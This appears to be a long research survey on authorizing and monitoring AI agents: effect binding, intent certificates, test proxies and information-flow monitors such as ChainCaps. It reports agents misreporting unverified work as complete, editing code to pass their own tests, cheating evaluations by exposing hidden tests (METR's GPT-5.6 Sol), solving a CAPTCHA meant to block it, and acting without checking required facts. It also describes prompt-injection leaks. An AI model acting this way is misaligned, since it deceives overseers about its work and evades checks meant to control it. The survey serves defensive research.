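A call can change more than its arguments describe, even when the approval is bound to that exact call. Zhang and colleagues consider an application that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database contains a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data changes. The trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved, and the call still returns success.

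An approver can't detect a hidden effect if the request looks the same without it. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that look identical before execution, but one case in each pair has a hidden extra effect. An approver that sees only the request has to treat both cases the same way, so the clean cases it allows and the hidden effects it stops can total at most 38. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 clean cases and stopped 30 hidden effects. A better model could allow a different number of clean cases, but it couldn't raise the total above 38. Checking the result after execution allowed all 38 clean cases and caught all 38 hidden effects.

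With EffectMatch, the application therefore approves a result. It writes a manifest that lists the permitted changes and the state that must stay fixed. In one test case, order ORD-7281 contains a phone that has already arrived and a phone case that has not shipped. The customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. The manifest permits four changes, and everything else, including the phone, must stay the same.

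| Field | Before | Approved result |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | partially delivered | partially cancelled |
| Phone case: status | confirmed | cancelled |
| Phone case: refund amount | none | 35 |
| Phone case: refund method | none | split |

The runtime converts the manifest into a list of approved changes, A, which counts identical changes separately. It binds A to the party that approved it, the current state of the data, the version of the plan and one execution. If the company approves a payment to a vendor and then blocklists that vendor, the state no longer matches and the approval lapses.

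Before carrying out the approved action, the runtime marks the approval as used in a single atomic step, so a retry or a second worker can't reuse it. If the system crashes after that, the approval stays used. This prevents a duplicate payment, but someone has to authorise a new attempt.

The agent's command then runs inside a database transaction, which the runtime can still undo. The runtime records every change within a registered set of tables, including those made by triggers, and collects them in a second list, E. There are three possible verdicts:

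- Exact: the record is complete and E = A.
- Diverged: the record is complete and E ≠ A.
- Indeterminate: the runtime cannot establish that the record is complete.

The runtime makes only an exact result permanent. For invoice 4711, E contains the extra notification, so the runtime undoes both changes. It also saves the verdict in a journal, which later steps must check before continuing.

In the order test, the researchers changed the refund from 35 to 36 after the agent's tools finished. The result still cancelled the item as requested, but E no longer matched A, so the runtime rejected the result and left the order unchanged. A check on the words "cancel order" would have missed this, because they don't specify the refund or what should happen to the phone.

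Many outside services don't let a caller hold a change open for inspection. For these, EffectMatch restricts the request beforehand and reads back the result afterwards. It can stop later steps after a mismatch but cannot undo what has already happened. If a payment service's reply is lost and the outcome remains unknown, EffectMatch returns an indeterminate verdict and does not retry automatically.

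### What the EffectMatch experiments show

The most informative tests used 12 business tasks. The researchers worked out the approved result of each task before execution, from the request and the initial data. They injected four kinds of fault, with 36 runs for each, and compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler method that discards the work if a tool reports an error. The table shows how many wrong results each method saved.

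| Injected fault | Direct execution | Discard on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted change | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Duplicated change | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Altered value | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Extra field changed | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The final state was still correct in the other 27 runs with a duplicated change. EffectMatch accepted all of them, while discarding on error lost 12 of them. On three database tasks, a rule that checked the submitted command caught all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command, but it missed all 27 hidden faults because they left the command unchanged.

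Zhang and colleagues also ran 206 business tasks, in which EffectMatch kept all 618 clean runs and saved no wrong results. The approved results in these tasks were copied from earlier clean runs, so the test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer. The tests with live agents provide little evidence about whether EffectMatch catches mistakes, because all 108 runs reached the approved state.

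A correct result can still lack a valid approval, as tests that removed parts of the system showed. When approvals were no longer bound to a particular execution, the runtime accepted 45 correct results under approvals that belonged to a different execution. With the one-use claim removed, replaying a request caused a duplicate effect in all 20 trials.

The added delays were small compared with a language model's response time. On 18 business tasks, the median delay was about 1 millisecond, although this made the operations roughly four times slower. On a PostgreSQL database, checking that no change could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The database version also locks the registered tables until it saves or undoes the changes, so other programs that need to write to them may have to wait.

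Writing the manifests is probably the larger burden. The researchers wrote task specifications by hand and calculated the expected values separately. An application that can calculate the whole final state of an order could often make the change itself, without an agent. EffectMatch makes the most sense where the agent's job is to understand what the customer wants and fixed business rules determine the rest.

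### When the target is not yet known

Some requests don't have an exact target at the start, so an approval given then can't be exact either. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". When the user says this, nobody knows which record the agent will delete. An authorisation issued at that point would have to cover something like "any duplicate", and the agent would decide what counts as a duplicate.

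Zhu and Wang use two certificates, which are short-lived records of what a request permits. The first lets the agent search and show the results. The system issues the second, which permits deletion, only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed. If the second certificate names record 123, a request to delete record 124 fails. The system also calculates the effect of the deletion in advance and ties that calculation to the call, so changing the target afterwards fails as well.

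The second certificate should name the record itself rather than its place in a list. If the user says "delete the second one" and the list then refreshes, "the second one" could refer to a different record.

A certificate can only narrow the permissions an agent already has, but it may still be too broad if the system misreads the request. In Zhu and Wang's end-to-end trials, the combined system completed no unsafe actions. It still accepted unsafe authority at rates of about 9% to 27%, depending on the configuration, though always as drafts awaiting review. A stricter version removed these drafts but made the system considerably less useful.

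### A correct permission for a mistyped object

An agent can also correctly judge that an action is allowed and then attach that permission to the wrong thing. *Deny Without Disabling* reports a case in which four agents running Qwen3-32B worked in sequence. The last agent prepared a correct action on an operational record and correctly stated that the policy allowed it. But when it selected the action in a separate field, it added a full stop to the record's identifier.

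The runtime compared the selected action with the registered authorisation and rejected it. A check of the agent's statement alone would have passed. This was the only failure of its kind in 480 test cases, and the only harm was that a legitimate action was blocked. The same error could change the wrong data in a system that guesses at the nearest matching name, or where the mistyped identifier belongs to another record.

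The researchers then gave the decision to a separate model that received only the policy, the record's identifier, the policy version and the proposed action. That model selected the original action unchanged, and the runtime carried it out. Ordinary software could copy the identifier, since that needs no judgment, leaving the model only the yes-or-no decision.

### What exact binding cannot prove

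Effect binding ensures that if a run passes the approval check, the executed action is the one the approver accepted. The user also needs that action to be legitimate, which effect binding guarantees only if approvers never accept an illegitimate action.

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks in security protocols. Some of the proofs assume that the person decides from the trusted part of the card. Without this assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent writes "send 5 to alice" beside a call that pays 500 to an attacker. The person believes the explanation and accepts, yet the proof that the phone signed exactly the executed action still holds.

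The invoice run with report.csv is harder because the problem can occur even when the pending call is described accurately. A trusted card would correctly show the auditor's address and the file name. Adding a digest of the file would stop the agent from swapping it after approval, but the file would already contain the raw rows when it was approved. EffectMatch would report an exact result if the manifest permitted one email to the auditor with that file attached. To catch the problem, someone would have to specify what the file may contain, or the approver would need to know which data the file came from.

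Binding might even make the aftermath worse for the user. Anyone investigating the leak would find a valid signature from the user's phone on the exact email that disclosed the rows, and that record would show no sign of the planted note.

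## How passed tests and finished subtasks replace the task itself

Tests and completion reports check whether an agent achieved a result, not whether it did so legitimately. They often fail as proxies because the agent can't see the final criterion for judging its work, so it relies on a substitute, such as a few sample tests supplied with the task or a test it wrote itself. It changes its work until the substitute passes, then stops.

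In the invoice workflow, the agent might treat the reconciliation as finished once the ledger total equals the invoice total. Suppose it has counted one supplier's invoice twice and left out another supplier's invoice for the same amount. The totals still match, so the agent reports that everything reconciles, and the auditor gets a table with two wrong rows.

### A mismatch that fell to zero

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed case of this in *Finding the Right Fit*. They compared harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, returns errors and decides when a run ends. One of their tasks, from a set of hard command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 4, is to design the hardware for an 8-bit game console. The simulated video output must match a reference frame pixel by pixel. The agent gets a test program for the console but not the reference frame, so it needs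 its own way to check that the picture is right.

Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, compared the design's output with its own model of the console. Real repairs to the design cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. The agent then got a mismatch of zero by comparing frame 40 of the design with frame 60 of its own model, and treated this as proof that the output was exact. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong, about 0.2%, and the task counted as failed. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi K3 also reached zero, but by fixing the remaining defect, and it passed every test.

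openJiuwen asks the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes. Here the agent spent seven more turns re-checking with the same comparison and again reported an exact match. The request appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, and it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read. Asking an agent to look again probably helps only if it looks at something new.

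### What retrying does to a check

Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts at a task are good, and the check passes every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 first attempts, the 20 good ones pass and so do 4 of the 80 bad ones, so with one attempt per task, 4% of tasks end in a false pass. If the agent retries until the check passes, every task eventually ends in a pass, and about 17% of those passes (4 of every 24) are false.

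If 1% of attempts are good, then out of every 100 attempts the check passes 1 good one and about 5 bad ones, so about 83% of eventual passes are false. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are good and f is the share of bad attempts that pass, the share of passes that are false is f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

| | 20% of attempts are good | 1% of attempts are good |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt: correct pass | 20% | 1% |
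| One attempt: false pass | 4% | 5% |
| One attempt: visible failure | 76% | 94% |
| Retry until pass: correct pass | 83% | 17% |
| Retry until pass: false pass | 17% | 83% |

For any single task, a pass is as trustworthy after ten attempts as after one. Retrying turns visible failures into passes, and how many of those are correct depends on how often the agent gets the task right. Retrying may be worthwhile on the easier task, where it raises correct results from 20% to 83%. On the harder task, it usually replaces a visible failure with a false pass.

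Retrying makes passes less trustworthy across a mixed set of tasks. If half the tasks are easier and half are harder, about 30% of passes are false when the agent gets one attempt at each task, and about 50% are false when it retries until it passes. The share rises because the harder tasks that would have failed after one attempt now all end in a pass.

A stricter check helps, but it can still leave many false passes. If it lets through 1% of bad attempts instead of 5%, the share of passes that are false drops from 17% to about 4% on the easier task, but is still about 50% on the harder one. Capping attempts also helps. With at most three, the easier task ends in a false pass about 9% of the time.

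All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. An agent that resubmits the same wrong program to the same test will fail again. An agent that reads the error message may fix the defect, which raises p, or add a special case for the tested input, which raises f. If the agent misread the task and wrote the test from the same misreading, almost every bad attempt passes, so a false pass is likely on the first try.

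### Reports of finished work

Li and colleagues reviewed all 45 Terminal-Bench tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. Thirty-five of the runs ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test code. The grader failed the items that the agent had dismissed.

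This covers one model in one harness, with one run per task, and leaves out the 18 tasks Kimi passed. If those 18 runs all ended with the same claim, the claim was true about a third of the time.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) looked at reports from both failed and passed work. Its benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left behind, and a separate verifier grades it, mostly with hidden tests. Nine models attempted each task four times.

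The researchers sampled 2,157 final reports across models and outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each one without being told which model had written it or whether the step had passed. An independent second labelling of 209 steps gave the same label in 94.5% of comparisons. This suggests the labels are consistent, though both rounds could share a bias.

In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway. It cited the time limit in only 3%, and 19% ended without a report. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of their time limit, so most of these agents had time to continue.

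Agents also gave a clean report in 73% of the steps that passed. Across all models, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of steps with a clean report, so a developer who reads "complete, no known problems" should become only slightly more confident that the step passed. How much more confident depends a good deal on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, 43% of all steps failed, compared with 26% of those with a clean report. For Grok 4.7, the rates were 86% and 82%.

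Some of these failures are relatively mild. In 18 of the tasks, the agent has to make existing code faster, and it passes only if it beats the speedup of a reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps in those tasks, the code produced correct output but was too slow. An agent that has made the code three times faster might reasonably call the step complete.

Other failures resemble the game console example. In a task on web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. In a mail server task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a command to match a test it had written, although the official specification was in its workspace.

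Runs that passed the same steps differed mostly in what they checked their work against. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite for a network security protocol and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon had compared its work with only one other implementation.

A false report on one subtask matters more when the next one builds on it. Steps passed 70% of the time after a passed step and 14% of the time after a failed one. Some of that gap must come from harder tasks and weaker models, which produce clusters of failures. Zeng and colleagues propose starting each step from correct code to separate these causes from the effect of earlier errors. Whatever the cause, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks.

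### When the agent reaches the hidden test

Li and colleagues recommend showing agents checkable criteria where the task permits, which would prevent mistakes like the one with the frames. But an agent that has access to the test may pass it without doing the work.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

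| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so 270 hours is far longer than any task in the suite. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

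The lowest figure isn't a reliable lower bound either. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, and a task where METR detected cheating counts as failed even if the model could have solved it honestly. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

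A test score alone would have supported only the figure of more than 270 hours. METR could get the other figures only by examining how the model reached its results.

### Right results from skipped checks

An agent can also get the right result without checking the facts that made it right. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks an agent to cancel a reservation and mentions having made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, but the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final state of the database is correct, and a benchmark that compares only final states counts the run as a success.

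Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss or latent failure. The run correctly passed the final-state test, since the policy allowed the cancellation, but the same behaviour would break the policy with a customer who had booked last week.

Their detector builds on ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into guard functions for the tools that change data. For each such call in a finished run, the detector does the following:

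1. It runs the guard for that call and notes which facts the guard looks up, such as the booking date.
2. It searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that would have given the agent the same information.
3. If it finds neither, it records a near-miss.

The researchers ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Among runs in which the agent changed data, 8% to 17% contained a near-miss despite a correct final state. These percentages depend on how well the search recognises equivalent lookups. One author labelled about 400 runs by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex falsely flagged many near-misses because it missed lookups the agent had made.

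*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual calls in passing runs, so its rates aren't directly comparable. A plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its data-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. Guidance through the whole workflow reduced these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. A guard on single actions didn't reduce the airline rate and barely changed the retail rate. Skipped lookups may be less worrying than they look, because a guard that looks up the booking date itself, as ToolGuard's does, can block a wrong cancellation even if the agent never checked.

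Without such a guard, the harm depends on how often the unchecked assumption is wrong. Suppose the agent skips the date check in 10% of cancellations and 5% of customers misstate the date. If the two are unrelated, 0.5% of cancellations break the policy. That rate could rise quickly once customers learn that nobody checks. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic assistant that calculates the payment for anyone who claims to be a Gold member, without looking up the membership.

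Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested what agents do when facts are missing. Their benchmark specifies which facts an agent must establish before each action. Before refunding a charge, for instance, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, and reading the details of a different charge doesn't count. Across ten combinations of model and harness, when agents acted in the single-action tasks, they did so before establishing all the required facts 37% to 67% of the time.

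The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks. Three agents still acted in roughly half of them. In a test on a subset of the tasks, the record was available but contradicted the action, and the agents acted far less often. Near-misses therefore deserve attention, because an agent that acts without the evidence can't notice when that evidence contradicts the action.

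The agents were somewhat suspicious of unsupported claims. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 14% to 23% of the tasks.

### Judging the result or the route

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores results and procedure separately in customer service. Seven models each handled 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one example, a customer reports an unauthorised transaction to a bank. Under US rules, a bank that requires written confirmation must tell the customer so and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes even though only one gave this notice.

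Of the 840 runs, 582 (69%) reached the right result, but only 116 (14%) also met the benchmark's procedural requirements. A final-state check would therefore accept 582 runs, 80% of which broke at least one requirement. Counting the procedural requirements also changed the ranking of models. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tied on results at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 met both standards in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%.

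A language-model judge assessed many of these procedures, and in 329 of the 466 runs with a right result and a failed procedure, it was the only part of the grader that found a failure. Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts with an expert's on 120 runs. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes. The judge was therefore more often too lenient than too strict, and the 14% figure may be too high. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers, so none of this is a legal finding.

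Another of their tests best supports judging results alone. In the standard setup, the agent prepares a draft and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 submitted drafts itself, the share of runs that met both standards fell from 21% to under 1%. Without the checks on how drafts were submitted, the share was 18%. Nearly all of the fall came from rules about who submits the draft, which most customers wouldn't care about. A procedural score can depend as much on which rules are chosen as on how the agent behaves.

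Checking results has other advantages over checking procedure. Different routes can be equally good, and grading against a fixed procedure penalises an agent that finds a better one. Programs can often check a final state exactly and with little computation. Procedural checks are also proxies and can fail as other proxies do, since an agent can learn to make the expected lookup and ignore the answer.

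But a final state often leaves out part of what someone is owed. The bank customer is entitled to the notice, and the dispute record doesn't show whether they got it. Scoring only results can also reward the wrong run. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. In three harnesses, the agent stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, openJiuwen automatically sent messages telling the agent to continue, and the agent passed the test by transcribing its audio version and received full marks. Many users would have preferred the runs that stopped after asking.

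Checking how an agent did a task requires a record of its actions, because its own account may be wrong. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed agents to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and took a shortcut each time. The paper is a single-author preprint on older models, so the rate may not hold for current ones. In an audit, opening each file can be the purpose of the instruction, and a correct-looking summary wouldn't show that the agent had skipped that step. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents a tool that extracts such rules from an agent's instructions and checks complete runs against them.

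Lin and colleagues' approach avoids much of the trouble with fixed procedures. It lists the facts the agent must establish before an action and accepts any way of establishing them. A program can verify this from the record without a model's judgment. This seems the right kind of process check for actions that nobody can undo, or where the final state doesn't show whether the agent was careful or lucky. Steps that the law or the user requires for their own sake need a separate check. When a good test can verify the work and the agent can redo it, checking the result is usually enough.

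In the invoice workflow, the agent can open the files in any order, but the record should show that it read every invoice before it reported a total. If it counted one invoice twice and never opened another for the same amount, the totals would still agree, but the record would have no entry for opening the other invoice.

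## Tracking data and authority through a whole workflow

The final check in the invoice run fails because it receives the request to send report.csv without a record of the earlier steps. A monitor, software outside the agent that can block its steps, can supply that record by saving information at each step and carrying it forward. The check can then take all the earlier steps into account.

Existing designs differ in what they carry from one step to the next. ChainCaps attaches limits to each piece of data. Other designs keep a log of the agent's steps, a sensitivity level for the session, or a record of what the original task still permits. Before a call takes effect, each design checks whether to allow it.

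### How ChainCaps limits where data can go

ChainCaps, by Jiang and colleagues, gives every value in a run a budget, the set of sinks the value may still reach. A value is any piece of data that tools handle, such as a file's contents, and a sink is a place where data has an outside effect, such as an email recipient or a web address. Each entry in a budget pairs an operation with a scope, such as "write a file" with "anywhere under /tmp/reports". Permission for a scope includes every narrower scope within it, so this entry also covers /tmp/reports/june.

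Whoever sets up the system assigns a starting budget to each source of data and writes a description of each tool. The description includes a limit, Pass(t), on the budget of anything tool t produces. ChainCaps then applies these rules:

1. Data from a source o starts with that source's budget, Init(o).
2. When tool t makes an output y from inputs x₁, …, xₖ, the output gets the budget B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).
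3. A call may send data to a sink only if that sink is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a summary that combines public news with salary data that the agent may only display to the user. Suppose the summary could go to three sinks: the user's screen, a reports folder and the web.

| Value or tool | Budget or limit |
|---|---|
| Salary sheet | {screen} |
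| News article | {screen, folder, web} |
| Summarising tool | {screen, folder, web} |
| Summary | {screen, folder, web} ∩ {screen} ∩ {screen, folder, web} = {screen} |

The agent may show the summary to the user but can't save it to the folder or post it. Translating the summary wouldn't lift this restriction, because the translation's budget is an intersection in which one of the sets is {screen}. Paraphrasing doesn't defeat the monitor either, because the monitor doesn't rely on finding salary figures in the text.

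Many older systems for controlling information flow give each value a single secrecy label. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is awkward when the policy depends on where data may go. With m sinks there are 2ᵐ possible budgets. Ten sinks would therefore need 1,024 labels to distinguish every budget, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries, one per sink. They acknowledge that richer label systems can encode the same policies.

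### Why combining tools cannot widen a budget

Jiang and colleagues prove a property they call non-amplification. If ChainCaps allows a call that sends data to sink s without any special release, then s is in Init(o) for every source o whose data contributed to the call, directly or through other values.

The budget B(v) of any value v lies inside Init(o) for every source o that contributed to v. The proof is by induction over the steps that produced v.

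- Base case: if v comes straight from source o, then B(v) = Init(o), so the claim holds.
- Induction step: suppose a tool makes y from x₁, …, xₖ, and the claim holds for each input. Any source o that contributed to y did so through at least one input, say xᵢ, so B(xᵢ) ⊆ Init(o). B(y) is an intersection that includes B(xᵢ), so B(y) ⊆ B(xᵢ) ⊆ Init(o).

Rule 3 allows the call only if s is in the budget of every contributing value. The claim then implies that s is in Init(o) for every contributing source o.

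This makes rule 3 a sound check for the policy that data from each source reaches only the sinks allowed for that source. The proof assumes that the monitor tracks every input. If a tool reads the salary sheet as an input the monitor doesn't track, the sheet's budget is left out of the intersection. The theorem also does not guarantee that the starting budgets are right, or that ChainCaps will let harmless calls through.

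### Data that passes through the model

A language model can draw on everything in its context, meaning all the text it has been given so far, and the monitor can't tell which parts influenced a particular sentence it writes. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it whenever new data enters. Anything the model writes inherits that budget. This treats the model as a tool whose input is everything it has read, so the induction covers the model too. When Jiang and colleagues turned off context tracking in a replay of recorded runs, ChainCaps blocked 7 percentage points fewer attacks.

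The disadvantage is that one restricted document restricts everything that follows. Once the salary sheet enters the context, the context budget is {screen} for the rest of the session. If the user then asks the agent to post a summary of only the news article, ChainCaps blocks the post because it can't rule out that the salary data influenced the text.

The false-block rate was 45% on a set of difficult but harmless scenarios. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced it to 20%. But a reset is safe only if the software also clears the model's context. Otherwise the model could repeat salary figures still in its context under the new, wider budget.

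### Releasing restricted data

ChainCaps would stop the leak in the invoice run. If the raw rows have the budget {screen}, report.csv inherits it, and the email to the auditor fails. But the totals are also derived from the rows, so ChainCaps would block the email the user asked for too.

To allow exceptions, ChainCaps accepts one-time release tokens. Each is a signed permission tied to one request and to the data's lineage, the record of which earlier data it was made from. ChainCaps rejects forged or reused tokens. Someone still has to decide whether to issue a token, and that depends on what the file contains. Lineage isn't enough to decide, because a file of totals and a file of raw rows can come from the same sources.

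It may be better to avoid needing a release. The operator could provide a ledger that returns only totals, and register it as a separate source whose budget includes email to the auditor. The agent could then send the totals without a token, as long as it hadn't also read the raw rows in that session.

### How well ChainCaps worked in tests

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 harmless. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. Without ChainCaps, all five completed every harmless task.

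| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a sink outside its source's budget, or was used to authorise such a sink. ChainCaps enforces nearly the same rule, so the test mainly shows that the software can enforce correct budgets on live agents. The tasks focus on composition failures, so the rates without ChainCaps don't show how often ordinary agents leak data.

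The researchers also replayed recorded attacks against simplified defences based on two earlier systems, Fides, which labels values, and PFI, which isolates calls from each other. ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of GPT-5.1's runs, compared with 16.1% for the Fides version and 10.1% for the PFI version. All the replay percentages are consistent with a total of 168, the number of attack runs per model, so they probably include runs in which the model never tried the attack. That would explain why even ChainCaps's figure is low. Neither comparison tests the full Fides or PFI system.

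The quality of the tool descriptions mattered a great deal.

| Who or what guided the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive author | 27.3% | 50% |

A naive description can be too loose in one place and too strict in another, so it can both let attacks through and block harmless work. The attack percentages are consistent with 11 attacks, or a multiple of 11, so the test may have been small. The gap is still large, and the good result with a checklist suggests that the people writing descriptions don't need to be experts. ChainCaps added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call, so speed was not an obstacle.

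### Policies on whole paths

Many policies concern the order of an agent's steps, which a budget doesn't record. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a general form for such policies, a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is its path so far, s is the proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents.

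Ordinary access control is the special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes some paths less likely but can't stop an action, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

One of their example policies applies when an agent tries to send data outside the organisation. It divides the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. If the scale goes up to 4 and the most sensitive document the agent has read is level 3, an outside email scores 0.75. The monitor can keep a running maximum instead of rereading the whole path.

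Another policy prohibits information from passing between a bank's advisory and trading sides. If an agent on one side delegates work to an agent on the other, the transfer of information might not be visible in either agent's path alone, so checking this policy requires the shared record Σ.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ), the probability that the action violates at least one policy. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40, which could be enough to block an action that no single policy would block. The formula assumes that the policies are independent, so if all ten are triggered by the same document, it counts one concern ten times.

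A path policy can itself be an unsound check. One of their examples requires a human approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent takes an outside action. As written, approval of a harmless email at step 3 would also satisfy the policy for a different email at step 30. A better version would require approval of the specific email being sent.

The paper is conceptual and has no experiments or measured baseline. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company whose monitor follows this design. The monitor's scores rate severity and haven't been calibrated as probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem.

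Policy languages for paths exist. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids uploading a file copied from a list of servers unless the agent has rewritten it since. The rule takes the file's history into account, but an agent could presumably pass it by rewriting the file with the same server names in a new order. A budget would still apply to the names in the new file. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), lets policy authors write rules about dependency chains of any length, including chains that cross from one agent to another.

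### Rules on combinations of tools

A simpler approach is to write rules about which tools an agent may use together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) does this in a logic language. It records facts about each tool, such as whether it can read a database or use the network, and applies rules that deny a call when several facts hold at once. In the paper's example, one tool queries a database and another updates a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each is acceptable alone, but a rule blocks the update after the query because it could leak database records.

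The evaluation covered 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. The rules gave the right result in all 20, whether written in the logic language, in ordinary Python, or as instructions to a language model. Without its combination rules, the Python version still got all 12 single calls right but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows. Without explicit rules, the language model made five errors, four of them wrongful blocks.

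The score depended on whether someone had written the combination rules, and the choice of language made no difference. Ravindran and Deochake designed both the scenarios and the rules, so the perfect scores show only that the software follows its specification. They leave the tracking of data from call to call for future work, so their GitHub rule seems to depend on the order of calls and might block an update that contained no records.

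*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which applies its rules before the agent starts. Each tool has a policy that includes a sensitivity level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), the network zones where the tool may run, and whether its data may leave the organisation. When an agent requests a set of tools, the Compositor takes the strictest value of each property. For example, it uses the highest sensitivity level and only the zones that every tool permits.

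It checks the whole set because checking pairs isn't always enough. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the highest sensitivity level in the set. Taint mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out. Schneider and colleagues ran both modes on every combination of 16 policies.

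| Combination of policies | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs (120) | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples (560) | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures measure how many combinations the rules exclude in this catalogue, not how many attacks they stop, and there is no baseline. In the catalogue, opening files is classed as Confidential and web search sends data out, so neither mode lets a coding agent do both in one session. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so the invoice agent couldn't start.

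Another phase checks the data the agent actually reads. The session's sensitivity level rises to match the most sensitive item read so far and never falls. In one walkthrough, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries and tries to upload a file to the cloud. The Compositor blocks the upload and ends the session.

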